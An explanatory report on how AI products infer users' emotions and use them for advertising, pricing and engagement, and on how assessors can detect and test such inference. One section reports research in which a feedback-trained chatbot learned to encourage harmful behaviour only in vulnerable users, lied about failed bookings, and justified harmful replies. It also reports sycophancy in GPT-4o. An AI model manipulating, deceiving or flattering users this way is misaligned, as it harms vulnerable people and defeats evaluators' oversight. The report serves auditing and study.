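# Emotion-aware targeting and the regulation of affective inference in AI products

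## What affective inference is and how products use it

Affective inference means estimating a person's emotion or mood from something a machine can record, such as a face, a voice, a pulse, a written message or the rhythm of typing. Emotion-aware targeting means using that estimate to choose what to show, offer or tell the person. A music service does both when its software estimates that a listener is stressed and queues calmer songs. Affective inference is broader than the EU AI Act's "emotion recognition system", which works from biometric data such as a face or a voice.

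The research behind these products goes back to Rosalind Picard, an electrical engineer at the MIT Media Lab. Her 1995 technical report, *Affective Computing*, named the field and defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". Her 1997 book of the same title changed "influences" to "deliberately influences". Few colleagues took the idea seriously at first. In a short 2010 memoir of the field, also titled *Affective Computing*, Picard recalls that a journal rejected the original paper and that one reviewer called it better suited to an in-flight magazine. By 2010 she had co-founded Affectiva to sell the technology.

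### From signal to action

Products turn a feeling into a commercial decision in four steps. A device captures a signal, and a model converts it into an estimate of the person's state. A rule, or a policy learned from data, then picks an action based on the estimate. The person responds, perhaps by buying something or typing another message, and the response becomes training data for the next choice.

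The second step is an inference in the strict sense, because nobody can observe another person's emotional state directly. Picard was careful about this: "recognizing emotions" was her shorthand for measuring behaviour that goes with an emotion with high probability. Her report illustrated the point with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of something that changes over time and stays out of sight. The person is in one of three states (interest, distress or joy) and moves between them with certain probabilities. Each state makes some observations, such as a particular inflection of the voice, likelier than others. Given a run of observations, an algorithm works backwards to the sequence of states that best explains them. For a single moment the reasoning is

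P(state | signal) ∝ P(signal | state) × P(state)

The last factor represents how common the state is for this person in this setting. The same unsteady voice should therefore yield a different estimate at a funeral than after climbing a staircase. Picard suggested training separate models for separate contexts, such as home and work, for this reason.

The fullest account of the third step comes from research on recommender systems, the software that ranks films, songs or products for a user. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) reviewed 207 papers and drew a general architecture from them. The system fetches candidate items by ordinary methods, such as finding what similar users liked, and then re-ranks them according to the user's estimated feelings and the emotional content of each item. The estimate therefore reorders a list that would have existed anyway,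 and its effect is the difference between the list before and after re-ranking.

A programmer can write the re-ranking rule by hand, or software can learn it. EmoWare, a video recommender in the same survey, records viewers' facial expressions, sorts them into joy, fear and sadness, and learns what to show next by methods that include Q-learning. Q-learning keeps a running value Q(s, a) for taking action a when the user is in state s, and corrects that value after every response:

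Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward that follows the action, s′ is the user's next state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state, α sets the size of the correction and γ sets the weight of later rewards. The important quantity is r, because the company decides what counts as a reward. Suppose r is 1 when the user buys something, and lonely users buy more after a certain kind of suggestion. The policy will then drift towards making that suggestion to lonely users, although no employee wrote such a rule or perhaps even thought of it.

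The fourth step therefore depends on linking a response to the action that caused it. *Designing for Affective Interactions*, another Media Lab report, frames this as determining whether a specific computer action pleased or displeased the user. A shop may instead look at whether the action led to a sale. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affective AI Safety* that the classification informs a human decision in some deployments and directly triggers an automated response in others.

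### Five kinds of signal

The face is the most familiar source. MIT News reported in 2014 that Affectiva's software tracked the eyes, eyebrows and mouth through an ordinary webcam. The company treated a smile during a comic advertisement as a sign that the joke worked, a lopsided smirk when information appeared on screen as possible scepticism, and a furrowed brow as confusion or overload. Psychologists dispute some of these conventions about what facial movements mean.

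Speech includes both words and how they are said. Picard cites a scheme that divides the manner of speaking into voice quality, timing and pitch contour. A transcript of "I'm fine" keeps none of these, but a product that stores only transcripts may still have used the speaker's tone before discarding the audio.

Physiological signals include heart rate, brain activity and skin conductance, which rises with activation of the sympathetic nervous system. They mainly indicate how worked up a person is. Picard describes Jodie, a young autistic woman who learned that the event where she was to speak would start half an hour late. Her skin conductance, recorded by a wristband, fell while she paced, rose while she made repetitive movements, and reached its highest peaks during her talk. The recording alone cannot distinguish dread from exhilaration. It was still useful, because a friend who had told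 her to stop pacing said after seeing the data that he would not do so again. *Realtime Multimodal Emotion Estimation using Behavioral and Neurophysiological Data* (2025) describes such signals as more covert and continuous than expressions, but vulnerable to movement, noise and differences between individuals.

Unlike a racing pulse or other bodily signals, text can state what a feeling is about. Classifiers sort posts and reviews by emotion, and users also describe their feelings outright. Picard's *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion* treats self-report as one of two main routes to affective information, along with expression. But people edit what they write, and a composed message may conceal much of what they feel.

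A product can infer emotion from behaviour (typing, clicking, scrolling, lingering) without a camera or microphone. One music recommender that Hasan and Bunescu describe uses moving averages of only four quantities: the number of keystrokes, how long the user holds each key, the number of mouse clicks, and how long the user holds the button. When the user picks a track, the system stores those four numbers with it, and later recommends tracks stored with similar numbers. It never produces a label such as "sad". This is implicit inference, and an auditor who searches the company's database for a column of emotions will miss it.

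### What the estimate describes

A state is how someone feels now, while a trait is a lasting disposition such as extraversion. States vary in how long they last. Hasan and Bunescu, following the psychologist Klaus Scherer, distinguish emotions, which are brief responses to particular events, from moods, which are more diffuse and last longer. They distinguish both from attitudes, which are stable evaluations of an object, such as liking a brand. The same recording can be used to estimate both states and traits. For example, *MuMTAffect* (2025) is a framework for recognising both emotion and personality from physiological signals.

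The distinction between states and traits matters commercially because an estimate of a trait stays useful for longer. An estimate that a user is upset tonight is of little use next month. But a company that averages a month of nightly estimates has something close to a trait, "prone to distress", which it can keep in a profile for years. What a product infers therefore depends partly on how long it stores its estimates and whether it averages them.

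Models also differ in how they represent feelings. Some use categories, most often the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions: joy, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Others use two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited), which often run from −1 to 1. Joy is high on both scales and sadness is low on both.

A system can convert one form into the other. *Sympatheia* (2026), a voice assistant that adapts its replies to the user's emotion, takes the probability pₖ that a classifier gives to each category, assigns each category a fixed point (vₖ, aₖ), and computes the average:

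(v, a) = Σ pₖ (vₖ, aₖ)

The averaging that *Sympatheia* presents as a way to preserve uncertainty does so only partly. In an invented example, joy is at (0.8, 0.6), sadness is at (−0.8, −0.6), and a classifier gives each a probability of one half. The average is (0, 0), which is also the point for a perfectly neutral user. An assessor therefore needs the probabilities as well as the coordinates to tell the two cases apart.

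Each form loses information. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and excited, so they land close together on the two scales, and some systems add a third scale, dominance, to distinguish them. Ifländer and colleagues object that categories fold frustration into anger and leave out the target of the emotion. The target can determine how a product should respond, since a user who is angry with the app needs a different reply from one who is angry with a sister.

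### What companies do with the estimate

The commercial uses are persuasion, which is the oldest, pricing and engagement. Affectiva began by testing advertisements on recruited viewers. For Mars, according to MIT News, some 1,500 participants watched more than 200 advertisements, and the company related their expressions to sales. A client would then edit the advertisement for all viewers. Affectiva's co-founder Rana el Kaliouby also wanted a "mood-aware" Internet that would work like sales staff who read a customer's cues to judge whether and how to approach. This is affect-adaptive advertising, in which content, timing or placement changes with the individual viewer's inferred emotion.

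Surveillance pricing uses data about a person, which can include an estimate of their mood, to set their price or discount. A company might withhold a discount from a subscriber who seems too attached to leave, or make someone an offer when they seem least likely to resist.

Engagement means choosing replies that keep the user in the conversation. The incentive to do this is strongest in companion apps, which Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, describes as centred on a persistent character and a continuing relationship rather than a task. Unlike a task, a relationship has no point at which it is complete. Companies can still choose not to maximise time, and OpenAI has said that it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent, according to Built In's *Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT. What Does That Mean for Users?* Ifländer and colleagues add that engagement research tracks behaviour, such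 as session length, and that harm to a person's emotional life must be looked for separately.

The same technology has protective uses. In a 1995 report, Picard imagined a computer piano teacher that slows down and encourages a pupil when it detects frustration and many errors. A call centre could pass a frustrated caller to an experienced agent, and a chatbot could offer a crisis line to a user in despair. In a broadcast about Affectiva, the public radio station KUNM (2012) reported hopes that the technology would lead to better customer service, new autism treatments and funnier Super Bowl advertisements.

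One estimate can serve all these purposes because the rule and the reward determine how it is used. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, bar advertisements from ChatGPT conversations that show grief, loneliness, significant mental distress or unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI has to identify these conversations to keep advertisements out of them, and a company with the opposite aim could use the same classification to place advertisements there. Some of this is probably closer to detecting a topic than a mood, since the criteria include the subject of the conversation and whether the user discloses a sensitive situation. Which parts of a product's software receive a distress score therefore matters much more than whether the score exists.

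Picard saw the danger early but did not think it very grave. When a student asked whether the subject was better left unexplored, she replied that the worst outcome might be malicious manipulation of emotion, which was already common in marketing and politics. She did not address the fact that a system that learns from each response can adjust itself to one person, while a film or a campaign speech works on a whole audience at once. Her report does contain a partial remedy, which she called affective symmetry: a computer that infers a user's emotion should also show the user what it has inferred.

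### The example app

The test case from here on is a hypothetical companion app with one million monthly users in the EU and the US. Users talk to a character by text or voice, and a subscription costs $10 a month. The character sometimes makes sponsored suggestions, and the software keeps an internal score labeled "distressed".

The product estimates the distress score from the user's words, tone of voice and possibly typing behaviour. The score could affect the next reply, the choice or timing of a sponsored suggestion, a discount on the subscription, or the display of a crisis line. Any of these choices could then be trained on whether the user replies, buys or cancels. At this scale, a rule that applies to one user in a hundred reaches 10,000 people a month.

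Both halves of the business in the example have real counterparts. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* describes labelled listings that the company selects by relevance to the current chat, with only aggregate results going to advertisers. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company that filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, is far larger than the company in the example. Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reports that state attorneys general count more than 21 million American accounts in its data, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. According to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), the winning bid covers the platform, the models and the user accounts, and a court hearing is due in December. Old conversations are also a signal, and a new owner could use them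 to make inferences that the first owner never made.

An assessor of the example app has four questions to answer, in this order:

1. Does the product infer emotion, from which signals, and which parts of the software use the result? The answer has to cover implicit inference as well as the visible score.
2. Is the estimate correct, and is it equally correct for different groups of users?
3. What does the product do to people when it acts on the estimate? This means comparing purchases, prices, time spent and emotional dependence with and without it. A poor result on the second question does not make this one unnecessary, because a user whom the software wrongly scores as calm may never see the crisis line.
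4. Which rules apply? In the EU these are the AI Act and then data protection, platform and consumer law. In the US they are Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive commercial practices, and the laws of the states. China and Brazil have rules of their own, which matter if the company expands there.

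## Finding emotion inference in a product

To find out whether a product infers emotion, an assessor lists everything the product records and traces each input to the scores the company stores and the decisions that use them. The assessor then reads the vendors' documents, examines the tools the company gives advertisers, and tests the running product from outside. The outside test matters most for implicit inference, which may not show up in the company's files.

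### Following the data

A data-flow inventory has a row for each input. For the example app, with invented details, it might begin like this:

| Input | What processes it | What remains afterwards | Decisions it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed messages | Language model, distress classifier | Chat history, "distressed" score | Reply, crisis line, sponsored suggestion |
| Voice | Speech model | Transcript, perhaps audio for some weeks | Wording and tone of the reply |
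| Typing rhythm, session times | Analytics software | Event log | Timing of notifications and discounts |
| Recent messages sent to an advertising partner | The partner's ranking model | Unknown to the app company | Which suggestion appears |

An assessor can easily overlook the advertising row. A small industry now places advertisements inside chatbot conversations. Rijo reports that one start-up, Kontext, raised $10 million for this in April 2025, and that the advertising technology company PubMatic opened the resulting slots to automated buyers that December. If the app sends recent messages to such a partner, the partner can estimate the user's distress on its own servers and return only an advertisement. The assessor therefore needs a record of the data the app sends out as well as the data it keeps.

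If a product does compute an emotion score, the company can measure the score's effect. For example, it can replay 10,000 logged conversations with the distress score fixed at its average and count how many replies, offers and crisis messages change. It should also replay them with the score intact as a baseline, since a language model often gives different answers to the same input.

Searching a database for the word "emotion" can miss emotion inference described in other terms. To find papers on affective recommender systems, Hasan and Bunescu searched titles for words that included "sentiment", "mood", "empathetic", "surprise" and "serendipity". A company may use commercial terms such as "churn risk" or "receptiveness". Hasan and Bunescu also point out that every recommender uses its users' attitudes, because clicks and ratings reflect what people like. An assessor therefore has to distinguish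 responses to mood from responses to ordinary preferences. A workable test is to hold the purchase history constant and check whether the ranking still changes when a user's messages turn gloomy or their typing slows. If it does, the system is responding to something like mood.

Advertiser tools are also worth checking. An audience option named after a mood is strong evidence of an inference, but the absence of such an option proves little, because an advertising system can learn on its own which moments produce clicks. Sales material can also exaggerate, a problem the Cox Media Group case raises.

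### What voice products leave behind

Emotion inference is easiest to find when a separate classifier does it. For each stretch of speech, Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API* returns probabilities for items on a list of 415 expressions and 190 vocal qualities. It has shorter lists for faces. Hume AI markets the live scores as a guide to a voice agent's next response, tone or pace. Customers must save any scores they want to keep, so a company that discards them will have none in its database. But Hume keeps a record of each session's status, settings and reported problems, which an assessor can ask for to establish that the company was measuring emotion, and when.

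According to Hume AI's *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)*, Hume's earlier product, EVI, attached measures of vocal expression to the transcript of each user message, and answered frustration with an apologetic tone and sadness with sympathy. Hume announced that it would end access on November 13, 2026, and then permanently delete account data. If an app used EVI, the app company's own logs may now be the only evidence. Some of the expertise has moved to Google DeepMind, which hired Hume's chief executive, Alan Cowen, and several engineers as part of a licensing agreement, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026).

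Google's own version, "affective dialog", is a setting that a developer turns on with one line of code, after which Gemini adapts its style to the user's expression and tone. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* advertises models that understand and respond to users' emotional expressions. The outputs in Google's *Live API capabilities guide* are speech, optional transcripts and optional summaries of the model's reasoning, with no emotion score that an app could store. This is implicit inference in a commercial product. LiveKit's *Gemini Live API* lists the feature as off by default and unsupported on Gemini 3.1, so an assessor with access to the source code can look for the setting and should also note the model version. Even with the setting off, a model that takes in audio receives the user's tone.

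OpenAI's voice mode has moved in the same direction. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the original ChatGPT Voice used one model to transcribe the speech, another to write a reply and a third to read the reply aloud. Most of the user's tone was lost in transcription. Advanced Voice Mode put the audio through a single model, and GPT-Live, released in July 2026, listens while it talks and decides many times a second whether to speak, wait or interrupt. OpenAI explains that outside developers can set GPT-Live's tone and pace in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. An OpenAI template for such prompts includes an instruction to acknowledge a frustrated user briefly and move on to the next helpful step. This rule depends on the user's emotion and is written in plain English, so an assessor who asks for every system prompt will find it.

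The safety documents don't show whether a product responds differently to different emotions. In OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on deliberately difficult prompts testing how it handles emotional reliance, compared with 0.88 for its predecessor. The difference was not statistically significant. A regulator can learn from these scores how often the replies were acceptable, but not whether a sad voice gets a longer or warmer reply than a flat one.

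An assessor also cannot assume that a model uses the tone of voice it receives. Hume compared more than 40 voice models for a benchmark. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026) reports that some models with access to audio still relied mainly on the words and missed the difference between a confident "yes" and a hesitant one.

### Aura: a reply that changes partway through

A product can also produce an emotion estimate, act on it and discard it within seconds. *Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) describes a research system that does this using a webcam while a language model is still delivering its answer.

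A neural network examines a short run of video frames and assigns probabilities to seven facial expressions. Aura converts these into four states that matter to a tutor: engaged, confused, frustrated and bored. Because a blink or a hand over the face can mislead it, the system keeps a running belief b(s), the probability of each state s given everything it has observed so far. It then picks the action with the highest expected value:

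a* = argmax Σ b(s) Q(s, a)

Here the sum runs over the four states, and Schuchert and Holz computed the values Q(s, a) in advance by Q-learning, which EmoWare also uses. The reward is positive when the user is engaged and negative in the other three states, with a small penalty for each intervention. The actions are ways of explaining: an analogy, an example, an acknowledgement of frustration, a summary or simpler language. Each has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a fixed Llama-3 model. Aura can swap adapters in under 10 milliseconds and does so only between sentences.

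Twenty people, mostly students, used Aura and two ordinary chatbots to learn the difference between concepts that people often confuse. Interactions averaged 73 seconds with Aura, 93 with GPT-4o and 100 with plain Llama-3. Participants reported learning more with Aura than with plain Llama-3, but learning did not differ significantly across all three systems.

The more important result for an assessor is that no participant reported a change in the middle of a reply, even though they knew about the sensing and the researchers asked them directly about shifts in style. Aura also stored no raw video and used its emotion estimates only briefly. An assessor examining a commercial product built this way might find a camera permission and a folder of adapters, but probably no complaints from users.

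### Targeting that nobody programmed

A model can also learn to single out certain users without being instructed to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. The background descriptions of this minority included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising everyone else properly.

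Standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) did not detect the harmful behavior. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as before training. The remedies had mixed results. In a ticket-booking task, Williams and colleagues used a second model to screen harmful conversations out of the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead. When the researchers had the therapy model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, so a product's reasoning summaries are weak evidence of why it did something.

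These experiments used simulated users, and the cue was a trait rather than a mood. A model that can detect that a user is dependent could presumably also detect that a user is upset tonight, but the experiments did not test this.

Later work made the mechanism look less artificial. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The following month, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed, and that its routine evaluations had looked good. The flattery was general, with no sign of targeting. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that models they had trained to sound warmer were more likely to endorse a user's false beliefs, particularly when the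 user expressed sadness.

### The paired-input test

In a paired-input test, a tester sends a product the same request in two versions that differ only in emotion, and repeats this many times. A neutral version might be "I've slept badly since I moved. Can you recommend a mattress?" The distressed version might be "I've slept so badly since I moved and I can't bear it any more. Please, can you recommend a mattress?"

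The facts have to stay the same in both versions. If only the distressed version mentions a lost job, a cheaper recommendation may be a sensible response to the user's budget. A third version, the same length as the distressed one but without the emotion, shows how much rewording alone changes the reply.

To test a voice product, an assessor can have an actor record the same words in a flat tone and a distressed one, then compare the replies. ChatGPT has a built-in control for this test. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, the Standard option transcribes speech before the model generates a reply, so a difference caused by tone alone should appear with the Live option and disappear with Standard. Because the two options run on different models, the assessor should compare the size of the difference under each option, not Live replies with Standard replies. OpenAI keeps audio from Live conversations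 for 30 days, so anyone who needs the original recordings should request them within that time.

Each run should use a fresh account, or at least one with memory turned off. The versions should alternate in random order, because models, advertisements and prices can all change during a day. The assessor decides in advance what to record:

- **Offers:** whether a sponsored suggestion or discount appears, for what, and at what price.
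- **Length:** the number of words, or seconds of speech.
- **Warmth:** ratings by people who do not know which version produced the reply. Hume found that automated judges of speech agreed least with trained human raters on open-ended questions, so software is a poor substitute here.
- **Attempts to keep the user talking:** closing questions, new topics, and resistance to a goodbye, which some companion apps meet with guilt.

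Language models choose their words partly at random, so some gap will appear even if emotion has no effect. Suppose a sponsored suggestion follows 12% of neutral requests and 18% of distressed ones. With n runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 200 runs of each version it stretches from about −1 to 13 percentage points, so chance could explain the result. With 1,000 runs it narrows to between 3 and 9 points.

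However, running the mattress question a thousand times would measure the effect only for that question. It is better to write 40 different requests and run each version of each request 25 times. For request i, let Dᵢ be the offer rate after the distressed version minus the rate after the neutral one. The estimated effect is the average of the 40 values. To check whether chance could explain it, the assessor's software flips the sign of each Dᵢ at random, recalculates the average, and does this 10,000 times. If emotion made no difference, each Dᵢ would be as likely to be negative as positive, so the p-value is the share of these recalculated averages at least as far from zero as the real one.

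The same analysis on two batches of neutral requests should show no gap, and if it does, something is wrong with the set-up. Measuring four outcomes gives four chances of a false alarm. A simple correction is to divide the usual 0.05 threshold by four and require a p-value below 0.0125 for each outcome.

Averages can still hide effects on the people of most concern. If distress raised the offer rate from 12% to 62%, but only for the most dependent 2% of users, the average across all users would rise by one point. An assessor would need about 17,000 conversations per version for an 80% chance of detecting that rise, but a few dozen would be enough in a test of that group alone. The practical lesson of the Williams experiment is to repeat the test with account histories that suggest dependence, isolation or a recent bereavement.

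A gap that remains after these checks shows that emotional wording or tone changes what the product does. It does not establish that the company intended the change or that the change is harmful. A longer, kinder reply to a distressed person may be right, but showing that person more sponsored suggestions is much harder to defend.

### Checking what Meta and OpenAI promise

Paired tests can also check public statements about advertising. Meta announced in October 2025 that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the content and advertisements they see on its apps. It said it would not base advertisements on conversations about certain topics, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. Loneliness and grief were not on the list, and it is unclear whether "health" would cover a user's description of a miserable week. The change did not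 initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea, so test accounts need to be elsewhere.

OpenAI's promise is about where ads appear. When it announced its advertising test in January 2026, it ruled out placements near health, mental health and politics. Its current ad policies add the emotional exclusions described earlier, such as grief. As written, these policies protect a sad user better than Meta's list does, because they cover feelings as well as subjects.

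It is also easier to check. The assessor holds conversations that combine a shopping request with clear signs of grief, and matched neutral ones to confirm that advertisements appear at all. If no advertisements appear in n grieving conversations, the true rate is probably below 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% interval), so 300 grieving conversations without one would put the rate below about 1%. A chat the next day about shopping alone can show whether the grief affects later advertisements.

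Meta's promise takes longer to test because the effect would appear later and in another app. The assessor could randomly assign new accounts to chat with Meta AI about loneliness, hiking or nothing in particular, use all the accounts the same way afterwards, and log the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram for several weeks. The hiking group is included to check that the test can detect an effect of chats on advertisements. If chats about hiking bring advertisements for boots and chats about loneliness change nothing, Meta is probably filtering out the chats about loneliness. If neither group differs from the third, the test was too weak to reveal anything. The analysis should treat each account as one observation, because the advertisements shown to one account are not independent.

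### The example app

In the companion app, the inventory would quickly turn up the "distressed" score. The assessor should find out which programs use it, then ask the company for a test version with the score disconnected and run the paired-input test on both versions, by text and by voice. If sponsored suggestions still become more frequent when the user is distressed in the version with the score disconnected, the language model or the advertising partner is reacting to emotion without the score, and deleting it would not solve the problem.

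## Testing whether the inferred emotion is correct

An accuracy figure for an emotion score means little unless the assessor knows what counted as the right answer. Developers mainly determine the right answer by asking people how they feel, asking observers how those people seem, or having actors portray emotions chosen in advance. The same software can do well against one of these standards and fail against another.

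Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that much of the confusion in research on faces comes from mixing up three questions: how people produce expressions, how accurately others read the feeling behind them, and how others react to a face regardless of what the person feels. The second question matters for a companion app that offers a crisis line, because the app needs to be right about what the user feels.

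### Self-reports, observers and actors

Tests that use acted emotion are the easiest to pass. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) compared studies of posed and spontaneous faces and found that people posing an emotion produced the textbook expression far more often than people who were having the emotion. Professional actors' expressions are less stereotyped. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors responded to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotion categories, and only fear, happiness and surprise were portrayed with moderately reliable and specific facial expressions.

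Observers' labels are easier to collect than self-reports, and large training sets usually have no other kind. But Scientific American's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* objects that a rater who can choose only among words such as "angry" cannot record that a face is merely scowling. A high score against such labels shows that the software reproduces observers' judgments well. That may be enough for a film studio that wants to know whether an actor looks sad.

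Self-report comes closest to what a "distressed" score is supposed to estimate. It is imperfect because people can be in an emotional state without noticing it or being able to describe it, and users sometimes lie. Sensors do not solve the problem. Barrett and colleagues note that skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same during anger, and they found no measure of body or brain that reliably identifies a single emotion.

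El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, measured the gap between observers' labels and self-reports for speech. Their yardstick was the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which is 1 when estimates match the labels exactly and about 0 when the two are unrelated:

CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ / [σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²]

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between estimates x and labels y, and σ and μ are the standard deviation and average of each. Unlike ordinary correlation, the CCC falls if a model rates everyone too high.

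WavLM, a speech model, was trained on observers' labels for podcast recordings and then tested on MuSE, a set of 273 monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings immediately after talking. For arousal, the model scored 0.48 against observers' labels and 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings. For valence, the scores were 0.42 and 0.26.

The labels explain much of the collapse. Observers' ratings of arousal did not agree with the speakers' own ratings (CCC −0.04), so even a model that reproduced the observers' ratings perfectly would have failed. In IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations in which speakers rated themselves after watching the recordings, self-reports and observers' labels agreed fairly well, and WavLM's arousal score fell only from 0.61 to 0.53. El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing of the reports probably matters. Someone watching a recording of themselves is partly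 an observer, so an assessor should ask when a vendor collected its self-reports.

When a language model rated a monologue as highly significant to the speaker, its estimates of valence reached a CCC of 0.8 against self-report. For monologues of low significance, the scores were near zero. Companion-app users often talk about things that matter to them, so their valence may be easier to estimate than the averages suggest. However, the same model rated significance and estimated valence, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its significance ratings by hand.

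### How much a scowl proves

A facial expression is evidence of anger only if people make it when they are angry and seldom make it otherwise. Barrett and colleagues call these requirements reliability and specificity, and add a third, that the pattern should hold across situations and cultures. The largest meta-analysis in their review covered 76 studies and 4,487 participants. The expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% by emotion. The Scientific American article, which sets out Barrett's position, puts the figure for anger in urban cultures at about 35%, counting partial scowls.

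Nobody has a comparable figure for how often people scowl when they are not angry, because most studies do not report it. People also scowl when they are concentrating or hear a bad pun, for example. Without that figure, we cannot tell how strongly a scowl indicates anger. If people scowl in 5% of other moments, a scowl is seven times as likely in anger as outside it. If they scowl in 35% of other moments, the same rate as in anger, a scowl is no evidence of anger.

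Smiles are also an unreliable sign of happiness. Barrett and colleagues discuss a study of judo champions in which only 8 of 55 winners produced the smile that psychologists associate with genuine happiness, all while interacting with someone. People seem to use expressions partly to communicate with others, and a person alone with a phone may have no audience in mind.

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found that emotions occurred together with complete textbook expressions at an average rate of 0.13, rising to 0.23 with partial expressions. The intensity of the feeling and the intensity of the facial expression had a correlation of 0.30. They concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably produce their predicted signals. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), read the results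 more favourably, pointing out that the association is larger than 76% of the meta-analytic effects previously reported in personality and social psychology.

A correlation of 0.30 is respectable in social psychology, where outcomes have many causes, but it accounts for only 9% of the variation in intensity (0.30 squared). It can support a theory that faces and feelings are connected, yet be little help in judging how a particular user feels. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Jessica Tracy and her fellow commentators on the Barrett review want researchers to measure voice, head and body movements together with the face, which would presumably indicate emotion better than the face alone.

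The best evidence for widely shared expressions comes from a group that included Hume AI and Google researchers. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos. Facial reactions averaged over viewers predicted the average feeling a video evoked, with a correlation of 0.70 in the US and 0.80 in Japan. With a single viewer's recording, the correlations were 0.26 in the US and 0.14 in Japan. They may be even lower in everyday use, because the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively.

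Averaging helps because individual quirks cancel out. If one recording captures a share v of the relevant variation, N recordings capture

N·v / (1 − v + N·v)

For American viewers v was 14.5%, so averaging ten recordings captures about 63%. This helps a company that tests an advertisement on a panel, as Affectiva did. It helps a companion app much less, because the app has only one user and must infer how that person feels at the moment, while an average over other people shows how a video tends to make viewers feel.

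### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent scores vary mainly with the label and the emotional dimension. In the table, higher is better for scores without a percentage sign, but their scales differ between sources.

| Signal and model | Dataset | What counts as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, WavLM (El-Tawil and colleagues) | MuSE | Observers' labels | Arousal 0.48, valence 0.42 |
| Voice, WavLM | MuSE | Speakers' own reports | Arousal 0.03, valence 0.26 |
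| Text, Longformer | MuSE transcripts | Observers' labels | Arousal 0.11, valence 0.62 |
| Text, Longformer | MuSE transcripts | Speakers' own reports | Arousal 0.08, valence 0.32 |
| Customer-service text, RobBERT and ModernBERT | EmoWOZ-CS | Observers' labels | 74% accuracy, macro-F1 about 0.43 |
| Multimodal, Emotion-Qwen | E³mo-Bench | Emotion the material expresses | 0.52 on both measures |
| Multimodal, Emotion-Qwen | E³mo-Bench | Emotion the material evokes | 0.45 and 0.42 |

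The customer-service figures come from *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), an experiment in which 179 people chatted about invented problems with what they thought was a chatbot. A human operator typed the replies and tried to steer each conversation towards a good, neutral or bad mood. Outside annotators agreed moderately well with one another about the customers' emotions, scoring 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Their agreement with the customers' own reports was only 0.21. They noticed gratitude easily, since people write "thank you", but customers often reported fear or relief that the annotators had not seen.

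The 74% accuracy therefore measures agreement with the annotators, and it is inflated because nearly half the messages were neutral. A program that always answered "neutral" would be right about half the time. Macro-F1 corrects for this by giving every emotion equal weight, so fear counts as much as neutrality. It is the average of each emotion's F1 score, which combines the share of that emotion's cases that a model catches with the share of its predictions of that emotion that are correct. The models scored about 0.43 out of 1.

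Predicting the customer's next emotion before the next message arrives is harder still. Labat and colleagues got 53% to 55% accuracy from their combined models. GPT-5 nano, given instructions but no training examples, scored 16% in Dutch and 21% in English, well below the program that always predicts neutral. These figures are a poor guide to current products, because GPT-5 nano is a small model that stronger ones have since surpassed and because most participants were women in their early twenties.

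General-purpose models sometimes match models trained to infer emotion. On MuSE, gpt-oss-20B estimated the speakers' own valence about as well as the text models that El-Tawil and colleagues had trained for the task (0.34, compared with 0.27 to 0.34). A company with an ordinary language model may already have a working valence detector, even if it didn't intend to build one.

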